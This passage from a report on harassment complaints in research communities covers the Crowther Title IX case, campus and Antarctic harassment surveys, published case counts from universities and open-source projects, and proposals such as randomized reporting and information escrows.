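The judges assumed that Joseph had met the first three requirements but still ruled against her. The letters from parents gave the university a legitimate reason to investigate, and she had no evidence that the officials who fired her disbelieved the report. The court asked whether the employer honestly believed the report, which is a much easier test for an employer to pass than whether the report was correct.

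Senior officials at Georgia Tech seem to have hoped for a particular result, and Joseph had six days at most to answer the final report. An investigation with faults like these can evidently still give an employer a good legal defence. A lukewarm reference would be even harder to challenge, because the writer can say it was their honest opinion.

### Can university staff sue under Title IX?

The Supreme Court is considering Joseph's case together with that of Thomas Crowther, an art professor at Augusta University, also in Georgia. Several students accused Crowther of sexual harassment in 2020. The university found that he had broken its policy, suspended him for a semester and, before his appeal ended, refused to renew his contract. Crowther alleges that the university treated him more harshly than female staff (Manins, 2026, *Georgia sex bias suits may change employment law*). The university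 disputes this.

In 2024 the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Georgia, Florida and Alabama, ruled that employees cannot sue under Title IX for sex discrimination at work. Manins reports that eight other federal appeals courts have allowed such suits, so a researcher at Berkeley currently has a right to sue that one at the University of Florida lacks. The Eleventh Circuit also rejected Crowther's retaliation claim because *Jackson* protects people who report discrimination, and he had only taken part in an investigation of his own conduct. The federal rule on retaliation is broader and covers anyone who takes part in a case, but only the government can enforce it as written.

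The Supreme Court heard *Crowther v. Board of Regents of the University System of Georgia* on 30 November 2026. The Court ruled in 1982 that Title IX's ban on discrimination covers employees, so the dispute is whether employees can enforce the ban themselves. Georgia argues that they should use Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, which Congress extended to universities three months before it passed Title IX. Several justices doubted that Congress would have let university staff avoid a procedure that other employees have to follow.

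The employees' lawyer replied that universities receive federal money and that Congress meant the two laws to overlap. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson read out a statement in which the senator who introduced Title IX listed faculty hiring and promotion among the areas where women faced discrimination.

The court seemed divided (Whitehurst, *Supreme Court weighs whether employees can sue under Title IX*, 2026; Weisenfeld, *Supreme Court hears key case on how far Title IX extends*, 2026). Justice Amy Coney Barrett may have the deciding vote. She asked what the federal government, which supports Georgia, was afraid of. But she also suggested going "this far and no further" with rights to sue that Congress never wrote into law, according to *Conservative Justices Struggle to Find Coherent Reason to Block More Sex Discrimination* (Balls and Strikes, 2026), a commentary critical of the conservative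 justices. Justice Brett Kavanaugh found it "a little strange" to allow claims for retaliation but not for discrimination.

A middle outcome is also possible. Justice Elena Kagan raised the possibility that Title VII's detailed rules would still block the claims even if the employees win the main argument (Henderson, 2026, *Title IX Lawsuit*). The table shows what the two main outcomes would mean for people in research.

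| Person and claim | If Georgia wins | If the employees win |
|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student whose supervisor harassed them as a student | Can sue under Title IX | No change |
| Postdoc harassed by the head of the laboratory | Title VII is the main route | Title IX too, unless Title VII blocks it |
| Postdoc dismissed for reporting harassment of a student | Can probably still sue under Title IX because of *Jackson* | Can sue under Title IX |
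| Professor who alleges sex bias in an investigation of his conduct | Title VII is the main route | Title IX too, unless Title VII blocks it |
| Employee of a charity with no federally funded education programme | Title IX does not apply | No change |

A win for Georgia could also lead to disputes over doctoral students with paid research jobs, because a university might claim that their supervisor harassed them as employees rather than as students.

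Before suing under Title VII, staff must file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for job discrimination, often within 180 days. Title IX has no such requirement and no cap on compensatory damages. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that people who sue under anti-discrimination laws tied to federal funding cannot recover damages for emotional distress, which may be most of the harm in a harassment case.

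A win for the employees would help respondents as well as complainants. Both Joseph and Crowther lost their jobs after students accused them of mistreatment, and Georgia's lawyer emphasised this to the court. If professors in Georgia, Florida and Alabama could sue under Title IX, universities there might investigate more carefully, or become more reluctant to dismiss anyone.

Henderson reports that SCOTUSblog, a news site that covers the court, expects a decision by late June or early July 2027. Staff who may need to rely on Title VII can't safely wait for the decision, because a 180-day deadline for someone dismissed on the day of the argument would run out on 29 May.

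## Surveys and published case counts

Every case and lawsuit described so far began with a complaint. Most people who experience harassment never make one, so an organisation that looks only at its own files learns little about how often harassment happens. Anonymous surveys give a better idea, and published case counts show what organisations did with the complaints they received. US universities have plenty of both, but the other three designs have very little.

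### Students at ten universities

The Association of American Universities (AAU) ran large student surveys on sexual misconduct in 2015 and 2019. In 2024, ten universities from the 2019 survey, including Harvard, Yale and Stanford, asked their students almost the same questions. The University of Hawai‘i (2026) describes this newer survey as having replaced the AAU survey as the national reference. In *Report on the 2024 Higher Education Sexual Misconduct and Awareness Survey*, Cantor, Fisher and colleagues (2024) state that 42,133 of the 180,323 sampled students completed the survey, a response rate of 23.4%. They warn against applying the results to other universities because the ten were not a random sample.

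The share of students who have experienced harassment depends heavily on the definition. Since enrolling, 37.9% had experienced at least one sexually harassing behaviour, and 18.7% said that it had interfered with their work, limited their participation in a programme, or created an intimidating, hostile or offensive environment. The table uses the narrower definition for harassment. Graduate students are the group most like junior researchers.

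| Experience since enrolling | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment, undergraduate women | 31.5% | 29.8% |
| Harassment, graduate and professional women | 21.9% | 18.9% |
| Sexual contact by force or while unable to consent, undergraduate women | 25.7% | 18.9% |
| Sexual contact by force or while unable to consent, graduate and professional women | 8.7% | 6.4% |

The questions about sexual contact describe specific acts. Physical force includes pinning a person's arms or using body weight to hold them down. Inability to consent means being asleep, passed out or incapacitated by alcohol or drugs, and students were to include such incidents "even if you are not sure what happened". The survey therefore counts incidents that a complainant would struggle to prove at a hearing.

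Part of the decline since 2019 comes from the pandemic, when many students were away from campus. But the rates for the current school year fell too, which the pandemic doesn't directly explain.

Few students sought help. Women contacted a university or local programme after 30.2% of incidents involving penetration, and men after 15.4%. For sexual touching, the shares were about half as large. These figures overstate how many students complained, because students most often contacted a counselling service. Among people who contacted any programme after some form of misconduct, 14.9% went to the campus police and 7.1% to the local police.

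The women who contacted nobody most often said they could handle it themselves (52.3%), it was not serious enough (47.2%), or they felt ashamed or would find reporting too hard emotionally (37.8%). About a quarter did not want to get the other person into trouble. Of the students who contacted a programme, 41% found it of little or no use, and a third found it very or extremely useful.

In 2024, 57.6% of students thought university officials would be very or extremely likely to take a report of sexual assault seriously. According to Cantor and colleagues, students had become much less confident since 2019 that officials would take a report seriously or investigate it fairly. Among undergraduates who were non-binary, transgender or questioning their gender, the share who expected officials to take a report seriously fell from 49.7% to 34.0%. If complaints at these universities also fell over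 those five years, the cause could be less misconduct, less trust or both.

### Antarctic stations

The US Antarctic Program resembles an insular research community more closely than a university does, because people work, eat, drink and sleep at the same station, and many are seasonal contractors who need to be rehired the next year. The National Science Foundation's *Report Based on Findings from the NSF U.S. Antarctic Program* (2025) covers an anonymous survey that ran from May to July 2024. The organisers invited 2,760 people who had worked in Antarctica between 2022 and 2024, and 679 (24.6%) completed it.

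Participants went through a list of 23 behaviours, from sexual jokes that made them uneasy to penetration without consent. Of the 521 who completed the list, 212 (40.7%) had experienced at least one. The rate was 57.3% for women and 27.2% for men. The most common behaviour was sexual remarks, jokes or stories (26.7%), and 18.0% had experienced unwanted touching, such as a hand on the lower back. The foundation counted only penetration as sexual assault (2.5%) and put groping and forced kissing in other categories, so its figure is not comparable with broader measures of assault.

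The true rate could be quite different from 40.7%. Women made up 29.5% of the people invited but 40.8% of those who answered. Weighting men and women by their share of the invitations lowers the overall rate to about 36%. The survey's subject may also have attracted people with something to report. If they were twice as likely as others to answer, the true rate would be about 26%. The true rate could also be higher than 40.7%, because people who left the programme after a bad experience may have ignored the invitation.

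#### From telling a friend to making a report

The survey asked 235 people about their most recent incident. Of these, 94 had talked to someone about it, most often a workmate, 106 had told nobody, and 35 preferred not to answer. Nineteen of the 94 made an official report themselves, and 10 more said the person they told had done so. Therefore 29 of the 235 incidents, about one in eight, are known to have reached an official channel. The 20.2% official reporting rate in the foundation's summary covers only the 94 people who had talked to someone, although the summary at one point applies it to everyone who experienced an incident.

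People who told nobody gave somewhat different reasons from people who confided in someone but did not make a report.

| Reason for not going further | Told nobody (106 people) | Told someone but did not report (60 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Not serious enough | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Decided to handle it alone | 38.7% | 31.7% |
| Thought nobody would take it seriously | 30.2% | 36.7% |
| Did not trust that the person would face a sanction | 23.6% | 46.7% |
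| Feared social retaliation | 12.3% | 35.0% |
| Feared retaliation by their employer | 8.5% | 25.0% |
| Did not know whom to approach | 7.5% | 8.3% |

Fear of retaliation was about three times as common in the second group. People may start to worry about consequences only when they seriously consider reporting, or those who confided in someone may have had worse experiences. The survey defined social retaliation as being ostracised, excluded or judged. Its examples of retaliation by an employer included a poor performance review and not being hired again.

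Better publicity for the reporting procedure would probably not help much. Most participants (84.8%) already knew their options, and very few people in either group stayed silent because they didn't know where to go. Nearly half of the second group doubted that a report would lead to a sanction, and posters and training can't remove that doubt.

More than half of the people who had experienced an incident felt nervous or scared about meeting the person responsible. So many of those who answered "not serious enough" may have meant that the incident was not serious enough for an organisation to act on, rather than that it did not matter to them.

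Where and when incidents happen matters for the design of a complaints procedure. Of the most recent incidents, 40.8% happened in common areas and 52.0% in people's free time. A procedure that covered only working hours would therefore have missed about half of them. The procedure also has to cover supervisors, who were involved in 17.6% of incidents.

A smaller survey supports this. In 2018, a researcher writing for gCaptain, a shipping news site, surveyed women in the Australian Antarctic Program, and 63% of respondents reported inappropriate or sexual remarks in the field. She wrote that women often hesitate to complain because they fear it will end their Antarctic careers, and that the human resources office can be more than 4,000 kilometres away.

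### Fieldwork, open source and effective altruism

Clancy and colleagues obtained a similar figure in their 2014 online survey of 666 field scientists, most of them women. About 64% had experienced inappropriate sexual remarks at a field site, and more than 20% had experienced unwanted sexual contact. Few knew of a way to report it, and most of those who did report were unhappy with the outcome. The researchers recruited people through online networks, so the survey has no meaningful response rate. People with bad experiences may also have been more likely to take part, so the survey is better evidence of the kinds of misconduct that happen on fieldwork than of how common they are.

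None of these surveys gives a good estimate of how often people suffer retaliation for reporting misconduct. The Antarctic survey measured fear of retaliation. The National Academies' 2018 review concluded that women who were harassed were less likely to report it formally than to respond in any other way, and that many were right to expect retaliation or other harm if they did. An organisation could measure retaliation directly by asking everyone who took part in a case, a year later, whether they had lost work, references or invitations.

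There is less data on open source. In a 2017 GitHub survey of about 5,500 people who use or write open-source software, 18% had experienced a negative interaction and half had seen one. Most of this was rudeness. The figures are nearly a decade old, and the questions covered online behaviour better than behaviour at conferences or in shared offices.

In effective altruism, CEA's community health team began a project in 2023 on the experiences of women and gender minorities. The team started with conference feedback, the movement's annual survey and its own case records, and considered collecting new data. Conference feedback can show whether women enjoy an event less than men, but it misses anyone who has stopped coming. A useful estimate of harassment would need a list of specific behaviours, like the one for Antarctica, and a sample that included people who had left.

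### What Texas universities do with reports

Texas publishes unusually detailed case counts. State law requires university employees who witness or learn of sexual harassment, sexual assault, dating violence or stalking to tell the Title IX coordinator. The Texas Higher Education Coordinating Board's *Report on Compliance With Reporting Certain Incidents of Sexual Harassment, Sexual Assault* (2026) lists 223 institutions and university systems that must certify that they comply. Each institution's head must also publish the number of reports, investigations and outcomes.

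The University of Texas at Austin figures come from Davis (2025), *Chief Executive Officer Reporting Requirements under Tex. Educ. Code §51.253(c)*, and the University of Houston figures come from Khator, Bordelon and Walker (2026), *Chief Executive Officer Report*. The table also includes two smaller universities, with figures from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Summary Data Report Academic Year 2024-2025* and Abilene Christian University's *Summary Data Report* (2026).

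| University and period | Reports | Of which confidential | Investigations | Found a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas at Austin, 2024–25 | 1,213 | 841 | 47 | 11, with 12 cases pending |
| Houston, July 2025–June 2026 | 470 | 65 | 16 | 0, with 12 cases pending |
| Texas A&M-Corpus Christi, 2024–25 | 110 | 34 | 5 | 4 |
| Abilene Christian, 2025–26 | 36 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At all four universities, between 3% and 5% of reports led to an investigation. At Austin, more than two-thirds of the reports came from confidential staff such as counsellors, who may pass on only the type of incident. The university can't investigate these reports because they don't identify anyone. It also can't spot duplicates among them, so one incident may be counted more than once.

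Many other reports were outside the university's control or lacked detail. Austin closed 99 because the person accused had no connection to the university, and 116 because it had too little information. In 65 more, the complainant chose not to file or sign a formal complaint. Houston closed 223 because the person accused was unidentified or had no connection to the university. Two smaller campuses in the same system, Clear Lake and Downtown, together received 220 reports and opened no formal investigations. Half of those reports also concerned someone unidentified or unaffiliated. A community whose members have many different employers would probably face this problem more often.

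Austin found a violation in about half of the cases that reached a decision, 11 of the 19 from 2024–25 and 21 of the 46 from the year before. The sanctions Davis lists for the 2024–25 cases include one expulsion, two suspensions, two deferred suspensions and one period of probation. The other five findings concerned four people, whom the university barred from working there again. The university dismissed another 16 cases before reaching a decision, nine of them at the complainant's written request.

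Even within one university, a rise in total reports doesn't necessarily mean that more people are coming forward to the authorities. Austin's total rose about 5%, from 1,152 to 1,213, but only because confidential reports increased. The other reports, which the university has some chance of investigating, fell from 434 to 372.

These counts leave out reports that students make directly to the Title IX office, because the law covers reports passed on by employees. Austin and Houston do not publish how long their cases took, although 12 of Houston's 16 investigations were still open when the reporting year ended.

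### What open-source projects publish

The Python Software Foundation's *Code of Conduct WG transparency report 2024* is more detailed than most. The working group received 20 reports about 16 separate issues, met 17 times and held 27 votes, some of them on matters other than cases. It followed up on 11 of the issues. It recommended enforcement action in two cases about debates over the foundation's votes, and a warning in another. Most issues concerned language on a forum or on GitHub, and only two came from events. The group says it did not record a clear follow-up for some cases and has since improved its records. It does not publish how long cases took, how often members recused themselves or whether anyone suffered retaliation.

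Other projects receive similarly few reports. The Fedora Project, which makes a version of Linux, opened 14 reports in 2025 and 11 in 2024. It called this a slight increase in engagement, but a difference of three could easily be chance. The Code of Conduct Committee for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, received three reports in each of two half-years (Shuah, 2025, *Code of Conduct Committee report for April 2025*; Shuah, 2026, *Code of Conduct Committee report for October 2025*). Only one of the six was listed as unacceptable behaviour or comments in email. The others were about the scope or enforcement of the code of conduct, including complaints about remarks made in places it doesn't cover.

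Counts also change when a project reorganises. Django, which makes tools for building websites, received four reports in 2025. Its working group attributed the drop from previous years partly to a new team that handled minor problems on the project's forums. The lower count therefore does not necessarily mean that there was less rudeness.

Reports of possible incidents increased at GNOME, which makes a desktop for Linux. GNOME's *Transparency report for July 2024 to May 2025* covers 19 possible incidents, nine of which the committee could act on. The *Transparency report for May 2025 to October 2025* covers 25 in about half the time, though the committee could not act on many of them. The monthly rate roughly doubled while the committee had the same six members. Contributors may have behaved worse or become more willing to report, or a few arguments may have produced several reports each.

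### Why a rising count can be good news

The number of reports an organisation can expect is roughly the number of incidents multiplied by the share that people report. If a hypothetical community of several hundred people had 40 incidents a year and people reported 10% of them, it would receive about four reports a year.

| Situation | Incidents | Share reported | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|
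| First year | 40 | 10% | 4 |
| Same misconduct, more trust | 40 | 25% | 10 |
| Less misconduct, more trust | 30 | 25% | 7.5 |
| More misconduct, less trust | 60 | 5% | 3 |

In the second row, the number of reports more than doubles although nobody behaves worse. In the third, misconduct falls by a quarter, but reports still nearly double. The last row is the most worrying for anyone relying on case counts, because the community becomes much more dangerous while its case count falls. The calculation leaves out duplicates and mistaken reports, which would make the count even harder to interpret.

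Differences of this size are plausible. At the ten universities in the 2024 survey, women contacted a programme after 23% to 68% of incidents of penetration, depending on the university. Some of that range is sampling error, but if complaint rates varied as much, one university could receive about three times as many complaints as another with the same number of incidents.

A count of zero is particularly weak evidence of how much misconduct occurred. rOpenSci (2026), a project that develops research software, received no conduct reports in 2025. Its community may well be friendly, but a project with ten incidents, each with a 10% chance of being reported, would still receive no reports about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Without an estimate of the reporting rate, nobody can tell whether a project with no reports had no incidents or had incidents that went unreported.

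Some organisations encourage more reports. The Python Software Foundation asks people to report even when they are unsure whether its code of conduct applies, and accepts that it will take no action on some reports. The contractors who ran the Antarctic survey for the National Science Foundation recommended reforms, and proposed judging them by whether a later survey shows fewer people experiencing harassment and more formal reports. Few complaints committees could make that judgement from their own records, because they need a survey to estimate how many people experience harassment.

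A rise in complaints can mean that misconduct has increased or that trust has grown, and managers are wrong to always assume either. The reasons people give for staying silent can help to tell the two apart. If fewer people say that they fear retaliation or expect no sanction, greater trust becomes a more likely explanation.

### Can anyone compare the four designs?

No published data allow a direct comparison. The Texas figures cover reports from university employees of sexual misconduct, dating violence and stalking, while open-source projects count everything from harassment to rude comments about someone's code. A university's 1,213 reports and a software project's 20 also come from communities of very different sizes, so the counts can't be used to judge which procedure works better.

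CEA's community health team describes the kinds of cases it handles but does not regularly publish totals of complaints, outcomes or exclusions. Its record of one broken confidence by August 2024 is hard to judge without knowing how many confidences it kept. The public mostly learns about professional societies' cases through individual sanctions, such as those against Marcy, Li and Summers. A list of sanctions leaves out complaints that the society rejected, passed to an employer or never investigated.

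A fair comparison would need the same survey questions in each community, asked of people who had left as well as those who stayed. Each body would also need to count complaints in the same way and record how many it investigated, how many respondents it found responsible, how long each case took and what happened to the complainant afterwards. Even then, the communities' members differ in age, sex and working conditions, so a lower rate of harassment might not be due to the complaints procedure.

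In a small organisation, a table with one complaint and one dismissal may identify both people. The National Science Foundation withheld some breakdowns by age and income to protect confidentiality, even with 679 participants. A non-profit of eight people could not safely publish its own annual count. Several organisations could instead send their figures to an outsider, who would publish a combined total every few years.

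## Experiments and models of reporting

The Antarctic survey recorded why people did not report harassment, but a survey can't show what would change their minds. Economists and lawyers have studied that question with mathematical models, and one group tested a solution with more than 2,000 factory workers. The main proposals are to hide real complaints among ones a computer adds at random, and to hold a complaint until someone else names the same person.

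### Why anonymity fails in a small group

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) argue in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* that promising anonymity does little when few people know about the misconduct. If one of two police officers on patrol takes a bribe, only the other could have reported it. A professor with two doctoral students can work out who complained almost as easily.

Their model has an organisation, a supervisor who may misbehave, and a witness who knows whether the supervisor did. It runs in four steps:

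1. The organisation announces how often it will investigate after a report, and how often it will investigate without one.
2. The supervisor decides whether to misbehave, and may threaten to punish the witness if an investigation follows.
3. The witness decides whether to report.
4. The organisation investigates or does nothing. The supervisor sees only which of these happened, and carries out the threat if there is an investigation.

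If the organisation investigates only after a report, an investigation proves that the witness spoke, so the supervisor can threaten severe retaliation for reporting. The witness keeps quiet, no investigation follows, and the supervisor never has to carry out the threat. An outsider would see no complaints and no retaliation, just as in a workplace without misconduct.

If the organisation also investigates some supervisors nobody has complained about, a supervisor who carries out the threat has to punish some witnesses who stayed silent, which takes effort and may attract attention. Silence also protects witnesses less. Whether threats are worthwhile depends on the ratio between the two rates of investigation. With the payoffs that Chassang and Padró i Miquel use in one illustration, threats stop being worthwhile once the organisation investigates unreported supervisors at least a tenth as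 often as reported ones. The policy that prevents misconduct with the fewest investigations would then investigate half of the reported supervisors and about 5% of the others.

Ignoring half of all harassment complaints at random would be indefensible. Chassang and Padró i Miquel recognise that this looks suspicious and suggest that an organisation could instead investigate every report. It would then have to investigate about 10% of the supervisors nobody had reported, to keep the same ratio between the investigation rates for reported and unreported supervisors.

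An "investigation" here can be anything that the supervisor notices. Suppose a funder with 50 grantees receives complaints about the heads of two of them. It interviews staff at both organisations and at a random tenth of the other 48. On average it visits about seven organisations, so a head who gets a visit can infer only about a 29% chance that somebody complained. The random visits have to look the same as the others, with the same questions and interviewers.

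British accounting may provide a real example. Until 2004 the Financial Reporting Review Panel, which checked companies' accounts, opened investigations only after complaints. It then began reviewing 180 to 270 companies a year whether or not anyone had complained, and complaints rose from about four a year to about 50. A company's auditor is often best placed to report it, and could now do so without the client being sure that the auditor had complained. Chassang and Padró i Miquel call this only a suggestive anecdote, because accounting standards were changing across Europe at the same time.

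#### False reports

The same uncertainty also protects people who lie. If some witnesses would gain from an investigation of an innocent supervisor, the number of complaints becomes a poor guide to misconduct. In one of the paper's examples, a policy change cuts the share of supervisors with a complaint against them from 70% to 30%, while the share who misbehave rises from zero to 30%.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel therefore recommend changing the policy in two stages. The organisation first investigates enough unreported people that witnesses become willing to complain. It then raises the rates at which it investigates reported and unreported people in the same proportion. In the model, any change in the share of complaints during the second stage puts a lower bound on the fall in misconduct. The journal version, *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), makes the same central argument,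 that an organisation can respond too closely to reports.

An insular research community has small groups like those in the model, but its respondents may learn more than whether there was an investigation. An investigator's questions or a mutual friend can reveal who complained. Under Title IX, a formal complaint usually makes the complainant's identity known to the respondent. Random checks are therefore more useful for finding problems than for protecting a complainant throughout a case.

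### An experiment in two factories

*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of a related method at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer with more than 25,000 workers. The researchers tried to reach 3,578 workers at two of its plants by phone and interviewed 2,245 (63%). About four in five participants were women, while more than 90% of the managers were men. The interviews took place outside working hours, and senior managers were to see only combined results.

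Interviewers asked workers whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. For each type, the interviewer read out a list of acts, and the worker answered "yes" or "no" without saying which act had happened.

The researchers randomly divided the workers among nine versions of the interview. In about half, the computer recorded answers as the workers gave them. In the rest, it recorded every "yes" as given but changed one in five "no" answers to "yes". Interviewers explained this beforehand and told workers that anyone who said "yes" would not be the only one. If a list of these answers leaked, a supervisor could not tell a real complaint from one the computer had added.

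The nine versions also tested two other ways of reassuring people. Some interviewers first chatted about family and hobbies, and some left out the questions that identified the worker's team and supervisor.

The table shows the effect of random recording after the researchers removed the automatic complaints from the totals.

| Behaviour by the supervisor | Reported in the ordinary interview | Increase with random recording | Relative increase |
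|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 percentage points | 45% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 percentage points | 290% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 percentage points | 271% |

The increases in percentage points are similar, but the rates for physical and sexual harassment roughly quadrupled because so few workers had reported either in the ordinary interview. Neither chatting nor leaving out the team questions had a clear overall effect. Chatting may have made women more likely to report harassment and men less likely, perhaps because all the interviewers were women, but the sample was too small to be sure.

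Random recording increased reports of threats by about 12 percentage points among men and 3 among women. To check whether the larger increase among men came from ambitious workers using the method to make false claims against supervisors whose jobs they wanted, the researchers compared workers who had enough schooling for promotion with those who did not. They found no consistent difference.

#### Did workers understand the method?

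About 9% of the workers in the random-recording group got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong. When the researchers counted all of these workers' answers as "no", the increases were still between 3.6 and 3.8 percentage points. The researchers also asked everyone, without random recording, about another sensitive topic, supervisors who obstructed requests for leave. The two groups answered similarly, so the explanation of random recording had probably not just made workers more trusting in general.

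The reassurance may still have had some effect of its own, because interviewers told only the random-recording group that the system made it "safe to report an issue". Boudreau and colleagues suggest giving the same explanation but changing only one answer in a hundred. If that worked as well, the reassurance would matter more than the protection.

Surveys have long used random answers. In the traditional version, people privately roll a die and must say "yes" if they get certain numbers, whatever the truth. Many say "no" anyway because they worry about how a "yes" would look. If everyone without a complaint does this, a real complaint stands out again. Having a computer randomize the answers solves this problem, but people then have to trust whoever runs it. Even in the factory study, one interviewer did not follow the procedure for entering answers, and the researchers discarded that person's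 101 interviews.

Participants in the factories had less than seven years of schooling on average, and workers had little access to legal help. They also worked for a large employer, while many AI safety organisations have fewer people than one production team. Because of these differences, we can infer little about researchers from the percentages. The fear of retaliation is more similar, since in both settings a supervisor can damage the career of someone who complains. A research community that wanted to use the method would need an outside operator, because few people would trust a system run by someone close to the accused, such as a housemate.

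Reports in the experiment also had almost no consequences for individual supervisors. If reports affected promotions, workers would have more reason to lie and supervisors would have more reason to pressure workers. The factory experiment did not test whether the effect lasts with repeated use, though Boudreau and colleagues point to preliminary laboratory evidence that it does.

### What a recorded complaint can prove

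Suppose an employer surveys 1,000 workers, of whom 100 have experienced harassment. Sixty of them report it, the other 40 answer "no", and nobody makes a false claim. A computer then changes 20% of all "no" answers to "yes".

| | Say "yes" | Say "no", recorded as "yes" | Say "no", recorded as "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced harassment | 60 | 8 | 32 | 100 |
| Did not | 0 | 180 | 720 | 900 |
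| Total | 60 | 188 | 752 | 1,000 |

The employer sees 248 complaints, or 24.8% of workers. It knows that the computer changed 20% of the "no" answers, so it can recover the share who really said "yes":

(0.248 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80 = 0.06, or 6%.

This is the share who reported harassment. The true rate is 10%, and the calculation can't recover the 40 people who stayed silent.

Only 68 of the 248 recorded complaints come from workers who experienced harassment, so the chance that a given complaint comes from a harassed worker is about 27%. A worker picked at random has a 10% chance of having been harassed, so a complaint raises the probability but leaves it far below "more likely than not". Several complaints about the same person aren't necessarily enough either. If a supervisor manages ten people and all of them truthfully say "no", there is still about a 12% chance that the computer will record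 four or more complaints.

An employer therefore can't use these records to decide whether one person is guilty. Boudreau and colleagues consider dismissal inappropriate on such weak evidence and suggest milder responses, such as training, a more thorough annual review or moving a worker to another team.

The method is much better at showing what kind of problem an employer has. The researchers estimated that 72% of teams in the factories had at least one participant who reported threats, and 40% had at least one who reported sexual harassment, so the manufacturer could not have solved the problem by dismissing a handful of supervisors.

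#### Small organisations

In the example with 1,000 workers, the random changes would typically shift the estimate by about 1.5 percentage points. In an organisation of 20 people where one person says "yes", a true reporting rate of 5%, they would typically shift it by about 11 points, making the result nearly useless.

The organisation could reduce this error by choosing exactly four of the 20 people in advance and recording "yes" for them whatever they say. But a fifth complaint would then prove that somebody had really complained. If only one woman works there and the question is about sexist remarks, everyone will guess who it was. The factory researchers controlled the number of automatic complaints in a similar way, and acknowledged that this gives workers less protection if the data leak.

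As with case counts, pooling results from several small organisations would show how common harassment is across the field but not which organisation has the problem.

### Information escrows

An information escrow holds real complaints and delays passing them on. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposes one for harassment, in which a complainant leaves a written account with a third party, who passes it to the authorities only if somebody else names the same person. Complainants don't know, when they leave an account, whether anyone else has already named that person.

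Escrow aims to help the person who would otherwise have to report first. A lone complainant risks being called a liar and can't be sure that anyone will support them. People who report later are less alone, but the respondent can accuse them of copying earlier complaints. The blog Women in Astronomy (2014) explained this problem and the escrow idea to astronomers the year before Berkeley's finding against Geoffrey Marcy.

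An escrow can also improve the evidence. Two independent accounts of the same behaviour are stronger evidence than two accounts from people who have read the same news story. An account written in the week of the incident is usually more detailed than one written from memory years later.

In a fictionalised example from CEA, a woman wanted action on sexist remarks only if somebody else complained. This arrangement is an informal escrow. It needs no software, but a liaison has to notice the matching complaint and may be a friend of the respondent. A formal escrow removes much of the liaison's discretion.

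Callisto runs an encrypted matching system for survivors of sexual assault. According to Callisto's *connecting survivors*, a user enters something that identifies the perpetrator, such as a phone number, email address or social media account. If another user has entered the same detail, the system matches them and someone contacts each of them. Survivors can use the system whether or not they report the assault, so a match need not lead to a complaint. By the end of the 2021–22 academic year, more than half a million students on 38 campuses had access to Callisto's tools, according to its *Revolutionizing Support for Survivors of Sexual Assault*. That figure does not show how many matches the system made.

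#### How many people must come forward?

Suppose each person whom a respondent harasses would report directly with probability 5%, but would leave an account in an escrow with probability 30%. Each person decides independently, and the escrow releases accounts only once it has at least two. If the respondent harasses three people, the chance of at least two accounts is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6%, and the chance of at least one direct report is 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%.

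The last column of the table shows a system that offers both options, in which 5% report directly, another 30% use the escrow and 65% do neither.

| People harassed by the same respondent | Direct reports only | Escrow only | Both options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 9.75% | 9.0% | 18.75% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 21.6% | 34.5% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 34.8% | 49.2% |

With two complainants, an escrow on its own does slightly worse than direct reporting, even though people are six times as willing to use it. With only one complainant, it has no effect. Keeping both options is better in every row except the first, where it makes no difference, but this assumes that nobody who would have reported directly uses the escrow instead.

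Ayres and Unkovic simulate professors who each harass between one and four students, with an escrow that holds an account until a second student names the same professor. They assume that 10% of students would complain directly without an escrow. When one is available, 5% of those students switch to it, and 15% of the students who would have stayed silent use it too. The average chance that a harassing professor is investigated rises from 27.3% to 31.2%, but for a professor who harasses only one student it falls from 10% to 9.5%. Nearly three-quarters of the accounts placed in escrow are never matched. Requiring three accounts instead of two leaves 97% unmatched and makes investigations slightly rarer than they would be without an escrow.

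These results depend on figures that Ayres and Unkovic guessed after informally asking professors and students what seemed plausible. When they assume that 70% of students would complain directly, the escrow slightly reduces the chance of an investigation. The escrow is therefore most useful where few people report and the same respondent harasses several people.

#### Isolated complainants

The factory data suggest that many complainants would wait for another complainant who never came forward. If one participant on a team reported sexual harassment by a supervisor, the estimated chance that another did was only 8%. The chance was 14% for physical harassment and 17% for threats. Boudreau and colleagues conclude that a rule requiring several complainants could miss most cases.

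The figures probably overstate how isolated people were. Teams averaged 53 workers, but the part of the survey used to look for matches covered only about seven from each. If the estimated 7.7% who reported sexual harassment were typical of all workers, a team of 53 would have about four such workers, and most of them would not have been among those seven.

In a research group, the number of possible complainants may be that small. A supervisor with three students may harass only one of them. If two do come forward, an escrow means neither has to complain alone, but it does not hide who they are once it releases their accounts, so the supervisor could still give them a bad reference.

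#### Collusion and delay

Two people who want to harm somebody could agree to file matching false accounts. Ayres and Unkovic acknowledge that this may be harder to detect in an escrow than among open complaints. They suggest checking whether the complainants could have known each other, for example whether they studied at different times and live in different cities. That check is much less useful in a field where people share houses and attend the same conferences. Two friends may also be telling the truth, so a tie between them is a reason to look for other evidence rather than to dismiss the case.

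A dishonest user might also file a false account to find out whether anyone else has complained. An escrow operator can make this harder by checking users' identities and reading matched accounts before releasing them. But an operator who can read the accounts could also leak them, so one from inside the community would need the same recusal rules as an investigator.

Delay can harm both sides. Until an account has a match, nobody separates the complainant from the respondent or warns other students. The respondent may not hear about the allegation until years later, when the complainant has a detailed record and the respondent has no messages or diary from that day. Ayres and Unkovic propose letting potential respondents store their own accounts too. This could help someone who remembers an awkward conversation, but not someone who faces a completely invented allegation and had no reason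 to write anything down.

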